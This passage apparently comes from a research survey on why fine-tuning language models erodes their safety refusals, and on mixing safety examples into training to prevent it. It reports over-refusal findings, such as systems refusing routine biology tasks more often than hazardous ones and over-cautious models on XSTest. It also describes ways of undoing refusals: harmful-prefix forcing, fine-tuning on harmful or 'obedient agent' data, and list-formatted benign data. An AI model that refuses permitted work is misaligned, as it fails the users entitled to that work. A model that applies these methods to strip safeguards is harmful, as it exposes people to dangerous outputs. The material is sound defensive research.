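Chen and colleagues tested the theory on the base Llama-2-7B model, which has had no safety training. They first trained all its weights on Orca, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on other datasets. They varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and plotted the safety gap against the capability gap.

As the theory suggests, settings that gave a smaller capability gap gave a larger safety gap. Among the task datasets, the capability gap was smallest on Commitpackft, a set of requests to modify computer code, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's general instructions. It was larger on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. The results for substitute safety data also matched Theorem 1. Alpaca-GPT-4 has the same prompts as Alpaca, but its answers come from GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's answers. It protected "safety" better than Alpaca did at every penalty above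 zero. Limiting how far the weights moved could also keep the safety gap small, but it left a larger capability gap than the penalty did.

"Safety" is in quotation marks because Chen and colleagues used Orca, a dataset of general instructions such as summarising and reasoning tasks, as a stand-in for safety data. They measured how well the model still predicted Orca's answers and did not test whether it refused harmful requests. A model's use of Orca's style and its tendency to refuse could change independently. The experiments are mostly about how a model forgets one general dataset while learning another, and the side-effect view also predicts this forgetting.

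The experiments also fit Theorem 2 only loosely, because it counts only prompts that occur in both datasets. Alpaca and Orca contain similar kinds of request but presumably few identical ones, so applying the theorem directly to the training examples would give a limit close to zero. Interference between similar prompts through shared weights probably links the two datasets, but Theorem 2 leaves this out, as did Cho and colleagues' theorem. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that some setting of the weights matches the hybrid model everywhere, however similar the task prompts and the safety prompts are.

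### Limits on loss and necessary loss

All four theorems are upper bounds. They limit how bad the outcome can be, so they are closer to reassurance than to a proof of conflict. To prove that a trade-off is necessary, one would need a lower bound: for every possible setting of the weights,

$$G_s(P_\theta) \le s \;\Rightarrow\; G_f(P_\theta) \ge h(s)$$

with $h(s)$ above zero for some safety level $s$ that people actually want. None of the four theorems has this form, though Chen and colleagues describe their results as characterising "fundamental limits". Pin-Yu Chen used similar language in a talk in July 2025, *There's No Free Lunch in Safety in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. Kim and colleagues, whose gentler training preserved most refusals, concluded in the same year that poor optimization choices "often" cause the damage, rather than inherent trade-offs.

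When the datasets share no prompts, Chen and colleagues' assumptions imply that capability and safety don't compete, because the hybrid model is perfect on both datasets. Any exact solution with $\lambda$ above zero must match it, since a worse result on either dataset would raise the total loss. If a real model still loses safety, the cause must be something the theory excludes, such as interference through shared weights or training that stops short of the best solution.

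For prompts that appear in both datasets, however, a lower bound is easy to derive. In the example above, the target refusal rate for a prompt is 100% in the safety data and 13.5% in the task data. Any refusal rate the model learns will miss the two targets by a combined total of at least 86.5 percentage points. No training method can avoid this, because the datasets contradict each other. The theory therefore supports a real conflict between capability and safety, but only to the extent that the two kinds of data overlap.

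In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the loss of safety, though not the kind the conflict explanation needs. They start from the observation that safety seems to depend on a few directions in weight space. They assume that fine-tuning first moves the weights almost at right angles to these directions, but that the curvature of the task loss then bends the path towards them. Under these conditions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the lower bound by about sixteen. This would explain why refusals can seem stable and then collapse.

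Springer and colleagues call the fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent, the step-by-step method that nearly all training uses. But their bound describes only the path that ordinary training takes, so a safe and equally skilled model could still exist elsewhere. In the two-weight example from Evron and colleagues, training also reached a point that spoiled the old task, although another point solved both tasks. Springer and colleagues call for new methods that take curvature into account, which would make little sense if the loss of safety were unavoidable. They also didn't measure the bending directly, because that would take too much computation. A simpler score, based on how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions, mostly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones after full fine-tuning but not after LoRA.

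Their work also counts against overlap as a complete explanation, because they argue that similarity between datasets can't fully account for why similar-looking tasks do very different amounts of damage.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) contains a lower bound that more data cannot remove, but the bound concerns how much information human feedback can carry about what people want. A model might be unsafe because of that limit rather than because it became more capable.

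### Requests that are both useful and dangerous

The best reply for the conflict view is that legitimate and harmful requests often overlap in the fields where safety matters most. A chemist and a poisoner may ask about the same reaction, and a security engineer may need the same working exploit as a criminal hacker. In Chen and colleagues' terms, these are shared prompts with different correct answers.

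Suppose legitimate and malicious users send an identical message, and the model can answer or refuse. If it refuses with probability $\rho$, it helps a fraction $1-\rho$ of the legitimate users and stops a fraction $\rho$ of the malicious ones. These fractions sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Better training can't change this, because nothing in the message distinguishes the two groups.

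Real requests come close to this. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts narrowed 300 candidate requests to 150, of which 50 were ambiguous. They had to discuss disagreements and borderline cases because the right classification often depends on who authorised the work and on operational details that the request leaves out.

But the conflict in this example depends on the model knowing nothing beyond the message and having to either answer in full or refuse. A service can check who its users are, and in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue that a platform for verified life scientists should have a different standard from a consumer assistant. The model can also give a partial answer. Yuan and colleagues designed their safe-completion training largely for dual-use questions, which a model can often answer in general terms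 while leaving out the steps that would make the answer dangerous. This gives users more than a refusal would, but doesn't help a legitimate user who needs those steps.

Wintermute and colleagues also measured how current systems handle the overlap in biology. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that an attached file shows to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91.

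Nearly every system refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. A system that refused at random would have refused both equally often, so these systems did worse than chance and must have had room to improve on both counts, although the results at first look like a trade-off on which each developer chose a different point. Most of the refusals came from filters that providers run separately from the model, which seemed to react to alarming words. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, which made them a hard test for such filters. Even so, much of the obstruction to legitimate research in these results comes from crude screening, and the unavoidable part could be a good deal smaller.

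A deeper conflict concerns what a model knows, regardless of what it refuses. *Foundational Challenges* notes that a model with enough skill in biology might help someone make a weapon. If safety means that the model couldn't help even after someone removed its refusals, then skill in such a field conflicts with safety almost by definition. One proposed remedy is a "savant" that excels in some fields and is ignorant of dangerous ones, but removing knowledge may weaken other abilities too. ASR doesn't measure safety in this sense, and a repair that restores refusals doesn't remove the knowledge.

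If the overlap argument is right, a model fine-tuned to help with computer security should become more willing to answer dangerous security questions, but should still refuse most of the harmful requests it used to refuse on unrelated subjects. Restoring its safety should then make it refuse some legitimate security work, which a test of mathematics or general knowledge would not detect. *CyberDualEval* (2026) is closer to a suitable test because it scores both help with legitimate security work and refusal of misuse. The argument is much less able to explain why a model trained on cookery starts explaining how to make explosives, because the two subjects have almost no requests in common.

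## The view that cheap repair shows only how refusals are produced

A third view is that easy repair reveals little about why a model became less safe, because refusing is a simple behaviour. To refuse a request for a bomb recipe, a model has to recognise the request as harmful and then open its answer with something like "I cannot". On this view, fine-tuning mostly leaves recognition intact but disrupts the step from recognition to refusal. A few safety examples can then restore that step, whatever disrupted it. The ease of repair would therefore give almost no information about whether deeper aims, such as honesty, conflict with capability.

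### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a model starts its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its predictions differed greatly from those of base Llama-2 over the first few tokens of harmful answers written by another model, and much less over later tokens.

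The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way seldom go on to help. Conversely, when the researchers forced the chat model to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time.

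This shallowness suggests how harmless data could damage safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns high probability to opening its answer to a harmless request with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many task datasets have no such opening. The first tokens therefore produce unusually large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disturb refusals, which depend on the same positions. The timing of the damage is consistent with this explanation. During fine-tuning on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

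Raising the learning rate gradually over those first 10 updates, instead of starting at the full rate, prevented most of the damage. After training on Samsum, ASR was 3.8% with the gradual start and 23.4% without it. The model learned to summarize equally well either way. Its summary score rose from 25.5 before training to 51.9 with the gradual start and 51.7 without it. Kim and colleagues did not measure a new skill when they tested gentler training.

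Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the first tokens directly. Their method multiplies the gradient for each training token $y_t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the fraction compares the token's probability under the original model and the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. Once the token is 2.7 times as likely as before, the weight is 0.24 for $\beta_t = 2$, the setting for tokens two to five, but still 0.95 for $\beta_t = 0.1$, the setting for tokens after the fifth.

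Combined with the gradual start, the constraint on the opening tokens held the attack success rate (ASR) to 4.6% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, whereas the gradual start alone left it at 89.4%. On Samsum, the gradual start mattered more, and the constraint alone had almost no effect, leaving ASR at 23.1%. Protecting the opening tokens seems to matter most when fine-tuning trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

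If shallow refusals are the weak point, deeper ones should survive fine-tuning better. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, ASR was only 2.1%, with a summary score of 52.4. Part of the gain may come from the extra safety training, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised ASR to 55.2%. But the result suggests that refusals are shallow because of the usual training methods, not because of anything inherent in refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this. Its staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, even 20 to 100 tokens into an answer.

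### Curvature in the last layers

Guo and colleagues make the fullest case for the third view, and try to locate the damage inside the model. They use Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, they compute the gradient $g_i$ of the log probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights, then average:

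$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top \hat F v$ is the average squared slope of the refusal's log probability in that direction. The largest value over all directions, $\lambda$, is the block's sharpness. For an exact Fisher matrix, a small step of length $\alpha$ in the steepest direction changes the model's output probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$, so if $\lambda$ grows elevenfold, the same step has about eleven times the effect.

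After a safety-trained Llama 3.1 model was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals rose to 11.2 times its previous level in the output matrix of the final layer's feed-forward block, but fell in the middle layers. In a control model trained on science questions, sharpness for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognition to refusal in the last layers and leaves knowledge mostly intact.

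However, the rise could be a result of lost refusals as much as a cause. Guo and colleagues measure the gradient of a fixed refusal, which tends to grow as the model becomes less likely to produce that refusal. For a single token with probability $p$, the slope with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$. If $p$ falls from 99% to 96.7%, the squared slope rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, an elevenfold increase. So some sharpening is likely in any model that has become less likely to refuse. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

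The same problem affects a second finding, that safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. A model that has become confident in its refusals would show small gradients for them even if safety depended on sharply curved directions, as Springer and colleagues theorize, so the finding's apparent conflict with their theory may not be real.

If sharpness explains why fine-tuning weakens refusals, a training method that seeks flatter regions should protect them. Guo and colleagues tested one such method, ASAM, on models with extra training on 256 safety examples. ASAM reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples from 72.4% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5, but only from 85.7% to 77.6% for Llama 3.1.

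### Swapping internal states

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the last layers control refusal. They gave the same harmful request to the model before and after fine-tuning, copied the earlier model's internal state at one layer into the later model, and let it continue. They made the swap only at the position where the answer begins. The outcome is the refusal margin $m$, the score of the strongest refusal word minus that of the strongest compliance word. The effect of a swap at layer $\ell$ is

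$$E_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. The effect grew with depth, and the swap at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. If the margins were 5 before fine-tuning and −5 after it, for example, the swap would bring the second one to 4.69.

The figure is weak evidence of where the damage lay, because the model computes its first word from the final layer's state with only a normalisation and one matrix in between. If fine-tuning had left those two untouched, the swap would restore exactly 100%, wherever in the network the damage was. The weaker effect of earlier swaps is more informative. Even with a healthy state from a middle layer, the fine-tuned model tended to comply, so something in its later layers, or in its states at other positions, had changed.

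### Whether the model still recognises harm

The third view also requires that recognition survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues looked for it by converting the state at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's internal states that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected the harmfulness direction. To check that the two directions differ, they asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness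 direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally did not.

The second half of that test is weak. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work by directly eliciting refusal words. Since "No" is one of those words, the answer might have stayed the same even if the model's judgement had changed. The first half doesn't have this problem. If the link between the two directions is the weak point, strengthening it should help, and *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this and reports better safety with general capabilities intact.

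Recognition of harm can also persist well into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that when the markers that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted partway through the answer, the resulting internal states clearly separate harmful from harmless content.

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, found more mixed results. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten harmful examples or the ten "absolutely obedient agent" conversations from 2023, then used a simple classifier to look for signs of harmfulness in each layer. After the obedient-agent training, the classifier worked almost as well as on the original model. After the harmful examples, it still worked in the middle layers but became much less accurate beyond the 19th layer. Some fine-tuning therefore seems to disrupt the signal before it reaches the output. But they built the classifier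 from the original model's states, so it could miss a signal that had only moved to a different direction.

### Repair with a few examples or two words

According to Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% in both Llama and Qwen models after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They also recovered part of the safety without any training, by forcing answers to begin with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". This lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the one trained with about 10,000.

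A refusal prefix may work by exploiting a general habit of language, so it is poor evidence that anything from safety training survived. The base model in the 2024 work by Qi and colleagues had never had safety training, yet it also became mostly safe when forced to apologise. This weakens the argument that the model must have kept its own knowledge about safety because a two-word prefix contains none. Prefixes also fail in some cases. In the models that Leong and colleagues had attacked, about half of the unsafe answers remained even with refusal openings of up to 50 tokens.

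The repair took few safety examples, but whether it was harmless depends on which capabilities the model still had. The table gives Llama's MMLU scores before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and after repair with 50 safety examples. It also gives the attack success rate (ASR) before the repair.

| Earlier safety examples | Fine-tuning | ASR before repair | MMLU originally | MMLU before repair | MMLU after repair |
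|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Full | 74.8% | 66.5 | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| 256 | LoRA | 58.8% | 66.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| About 10,000 | Full | 67.6% | 63.1 | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| About 10,000 | LoRA | 31.2% | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.6 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25. Full fine-tuning had left these models with very little knowledge for a repair to damage. The ordinary Llama model had already lost nearly 14 points after 100 Alpaca examples, which is broad damage rather than a loss of refusals alone. Some repairs of fully fine-tuned models also lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 10.6 points in one Llama model and 13.0 in a Qwen model.

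The LoRA runs fit the third view much better. In these runs, the models lost a good deal of safety while their knowledge stayed close to its original level, and the repair did not visibly harm that knowledge. But Guo and colleagues did not measure what the models had learned from Alpaca, so even these runs don't show that a new skill survived the repair.

They did compare safety with two other trained abilities, and found that 100 Alpaca examples damaged those abilities less. For Llama, the science questions are a poor comparison because training on them had not improved its accuracy (92.6% before, 90.9% after). Qwen2.5 on questions about news articles is a better one. Training had raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca examples lowered it only to 37.9. The same number of Alpaca examples raised ASR from 0% to 67.5% or more in the safety-trained Qwen models. Safety does seem more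 fragile than another ability the model had recently learned, although this rests on one model and one task.

### Conflicting and random training data

Guo and colleagues found an attack success rate above 52% even after fine-tuning on the examples with the least gradient conflict. This is evidence that safety can collapse without conflicting gradients, but it depends on how well they ranked the examples.

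He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, developed the approach behind the first of the two rankings. They began by comparing each example's gradient with the average gradient of harmful answers, and found that this didn't work. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful answers gave an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the most similar ones. They then added the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests, and scored each example $z$ by

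$$\langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{harmful}} \rangle - \langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

With this score, the top 100 examples gave an ASR of 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%, compared with 13.0% for random examples. Guo and colleagues say their first ranking compared examples only with harmful answers, and their 52.7% is very close to the result that He and colleagues treated as a failure of the ranking. Examples that truly conflict little with safety might have done much less damage.

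The second ranking, from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses no safety data. It scores each example by the squared length of its own gradient, with an adjustment that favours longer answers. The score therefore measures roughly how strongly training on an example changes the weights, which is closer to disruption than to conflict. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.47 on the five-point scale. Without the adjustment, over 90% of the chosen examples had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens severely damaged safety, as one would expect if safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, but it also made the model much less useful.

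Guo and colleagues found a 76.2% ASR for random examples on Llama 3.1, whereas in tests by Guan and colleagues, random examples left Llama-2's harmfulness at 1.13, so the high rate is not typical of all models. Training on harmless examples can destroy safety, but the amount of damage depends heavily on the model and the examples.

The damage some examples did seems to have little to do with their subject. He et al. found that many of the worst ones were lists or calculations. They took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. It's hard to see how writing lists could be a skill that conflicts with safety, but a model that learns to begin with "1." is learning to begin with something other than "I cannot".

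The same study's result for mathematics is less conclusive. Training on 100 random school problems raised ASR from 0% to 41.0% and accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%. Training on the 100 problems with the lowest scores raised ASR only to 19.4% and accuracy to 19.2%. He and colleagues regard these accuracies as similar, but the model learned so little in either case that the comparison can't show whether a large gain in mathematics would be equally compatible with safety.

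### Agreement and disagreement with generic disruption

On both the third view and the generic disruption view, a model can usually learn a harmless skill without losing its refusals. The gradual start on Samsum is good evidence for both. Guo and colleagues combine the two views, proposing that ordinary drift in the weights does the damage and that it damages the route to refusal most. Their LoRA results fit this account, since LoRA restricts the drift and delayed the loss of safety.

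If only how far the weights move matters, rewriting training answers as lists should do little unless it also moves the weights much further. If refusal instead depends on the opening tokens, small changes of format can matter a great deal, even when the subject and the skill stay the same. The experiment with lists favours the third view here, although He and colleagues didn't report how far the weights moved.

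They also disagree about what a successful repair proves. If a few examples can restore refusal whatever caused its loss, an easy repair is about as likely under conflict as under disruption, and the probability of disruption in the earlier Bayes' rule example would stay at 0.5. The repaired model still proves that the skill can coexist with refusing obvious requests, but not that it can coexist with responding safely when harm becomes apparent only halfway through a long task, where an apology in the first sentence doesn't help.

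This is a reason to measure whether the restored refusals depend only on the model's opening words. A repair that retrains only those words should fail when someone forces the model to start with a few tokens of a harmful answer, much as Llama-2-7B-Chat did before any fine-tuning. If the repaired model can still refuse after such a start, the few examples have restored more than the third view implies.

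## Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data

Adding safety examples to the task data is a way to prevent the loss of safety rather than repair it. It still helps explain why fine-tuning weakens safety, because a model that learns the task and keeps refusing harmful requests also shows that the two are compatible.

### The combined loss

Suppose the task data contain $N$ examples, and a developer shuffles in $m$ safety examples. Training then minimises the average loss over the whole set:

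$$L(\theta) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + r\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad r = \frac{m}{N+m}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$ are the average losses on the two kinds of example, and $r$ is the share of safety examples. The combined loss is, up to a constant factor, the penalised objective that Chen and colleagues analysed, with $\lambda = m/N$. Adding 500 safety examples to 20,000 task examples gives a $\lambda$ of only 0.025.

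Researchers who study forgetting call this rehearsal, or replay. It works like alternating between the tasks in the two-weight example based on Evron and colleagues' work, but in much smaller steps.

A small share of safety examples can be enough partly because their effect on training grows as the model becomes less likely to refuse. The slope for a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$, so it becomes fifty times as large when that probability falls from 99% to 50%. The safety examples therefore hardly interfere with learning the task until the refusals start to weaken.

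The formula also gives a rough test for whether the two goals conflict. If one setting of the weights minimises both losses, it minimises the combined loss for every $r$ between 0 and 1, so $r$ shouldn't matter if training reaches the minimum. Otherwise, the compromise depends on $r$. But training usually stops before it reaches the minimum, so $r$ can matter even when the goals are compatible.

### Learning to follow instructions and to refuse

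Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, which are base models with no safety training. They used LoRA and trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase them as instructions and write safe answers.

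When fine-tuned without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training set) were enough for a large reduction.

Adding safety examples hardly changed general ability. With 2,000 of them, accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% without any. On AlpacaEval, in which another model compares answers to varied instructions, the win rate against a reference model was 33.0% with the safety examples and 30.2% without. AlpacaEval is the more useful measure here because fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches the model to follow instructions.

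However, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples (9% of the data) was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data lacked harmless requests that sound dangerous. Xue and colleagues later used such requests and greatly reduced over-refusal.

The safety the models learned also depended on how the safety examples were worded. Models trained to refuse harmful questions like "How do I break into a house?" complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

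These base models rarely refused requests before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that a model can learn both behaviours together. It is less informative about why a model that already refuses would stop.

### Keeping refusals while learning mathematics

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested a model that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, which has about 7,500 school mathematics problems, together with 2,483 safety examples from the collection by Bianchi and colleagues. They trained on the problems six times and the safety examples once, so safety examples made up roughly 5% of the training examples, counting repeats. They avoided the Alpaca dataset because fine-tuning on it made the chat model much worse at following instructions, lowering its AlpacaEval win rate from 82.9% to 26.5%.

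They used each of three prompt formats for both training and testing. Each table cell lists the results for the original model, after fine-tuning on mathematics alone, and after fine-tuning with the safety examples mixed in, in that order.

| Prompt format | Mathematics accuracy | ASR, direct requests | ASR, requests styled as mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 20.3% → 33.4% → 32.2% | 2.8% → 11.0% → 0.3% | 4% → 22% → 14% |
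| Alpaca's format | 20.6% → 33.1% → 29.5% | 4.8% → 46.4% → 1.3% | 4% → 41% → 13% |
| Chat with Meta's safety prompt | 6.5% → 33.5% → 34.3% | 0% → 18.1% → 2.5% | 0% → 38% → 12% |

The safety examples brought ASR on direct requests close to zero, and the model still learned most of the mathematics. Average accuracy was about 1.4 points lower than without the safety examples. Nearly all of the drop came from Alpaca's format, where training raised accuracy by 8.9 points instead of 12.5. The results with safety examples come from single runs, so the drop may be real or due to chance.

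The safety examples protected much less against the requests in the last column, which start like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The examples were mostly short, direct requests, and the refusals they preserved didn't fully carry over to harmful requests that looked like the new task.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the damage depends on the prompt. After fine-tuning on mathematics with Meta's safety prompt, the model had an ASR of 18.1% with that prompt but only 6.8% without it. Both tests used the same weights, so the distance the weights had moved can't explain the difference. The model seems to have become most compliant in the prompt format used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it only at test time kept ASR at 1.1%, with an accuracy of 30.0%, and required no safety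 examples.

### Replaying the original model's scores

Instead of just training on the refusals again, Alssum and colleagues had the model reproduce the scores that it gave to possible next tokens before fine-tuning. The method, called dark experience replay (DER), stores each safety prompt $x$ with the original scores $z$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2$$

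where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current scores. This preserves more information than a single target answer, because the scores also record which other answers the model considered plausible.

Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three tasks, including one safety example for every 20 task examples (250 for the 5,000 GSM8K problems). On GSM8K, DER lowered ASR from 66.0% to 0.5% and accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. On Python programming, it lowered ASR from 46.4% to 0.5% and the share of test problems solved from 20.7% to 18.9%. On classifying film reviews, it lowered ASR from 6.2% to 0.7% and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.4%.

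The loss in mathematics is 14 of 500 test problems, which could easily be chance. But scores fell on all three tasks, so I'd be cautious about concluding that the method doesn't reduce performance. The comparison also leaves out accuracy before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the new skill the model failed to learn.

A separate test of over-refusal used training sets in which 10% of the task data were harmful. After training on the GSM8K version, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model may have had some of this over-refusal before fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning may have removed it along with the useful refusals. The stored examples may also have added to it, since all of them paired a harmful prompt with a refusal.

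### When safety examples make a model less safe

In their work on DataRx, a method for choosing safety examples, Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, either at random or with DataRx. The table gives ASR averaged over the seven tasks.

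| Model | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe. When Llama was fine-tuned on GSM8K, about 72 of these examples raised ASR from 31.0% to 67.7%, while the same number from Aegis lowered it to 5.4%. Llama's math accuracy was about 66% with either set of examples or with none. Most other task scores also changed by less than two points, though Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.4% to 50.3% with random BeaverTails examples.

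This is partly because many of the "safe" answers in BeaverTails are not refusals. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer is a harmless but cooperative story about a friend who enjoys eating bugs. Fine-tuning on such answers trains the model to go along with harmful requests.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues had already found signs of this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). They sorted safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, then added 50 examples of a single kind to the Alpaca dataset in each test. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They also had GPT-4o mini write refusals to about 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails. These refusals consistently led to a lower attack success rate than the dataset's own safe answers.

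Even so, choosing refusals isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues also tried one of Pham and colleagues' selection methods, which takes only refusals and balances them across categories of harm. Llama's ASR was 27.9% with BeaverTails, still higher than with no safety examples, but 6.0% with Aegis, close to the DataRx result. The refusals in BeaverTails may be vaguer, or the classifier that identified them may have made mistakes.

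DataRx also considers what the model can already do. It compares the model's internal state $h^l$ at each layer $l$ with the average states for refusals, $C_r^l$, and for harmful answers, $C_c^l$. A request and answer $d$ get the refusal score

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l(d), C_r^l) - \cos(h^l(d), C_c^l)\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The method scores each request twice, with the dataset's answer and with the model's own, and picks the examples for which the dataset's answer scores highest relative to the model's. These tend to be requests that the model answers badly and the dataset refuses clearly.

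A simpler experiment supports the idea. Zhang and colleagues gave every Aegis request the same one-sentence refusal, then compared training on requests the model already refused with training on requests it answered unsafely. The second group gave a lower ASR in all three models, as expected from the $1-p$ calculation, because an example the model already gets right contributes very little to training.

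### How many examples are enough

Pham and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on the number of safety examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with safety examples. Without the safety examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 58% on harmful requests that use tricks to get past refusals. In the table, the selected examples are refusals balanced across categories of harm.

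| Safety examples added | Share of training set | ASR, random | ASR, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from about the first 250 safety examples. Careful selection helps most when there are few examples. For instance, 150 selected examples do about as well as 200 random ones. Pham and colleagues report that helpfulness on Alpaca-style requests stayed stable but over-refusal rose as they added safety examples.

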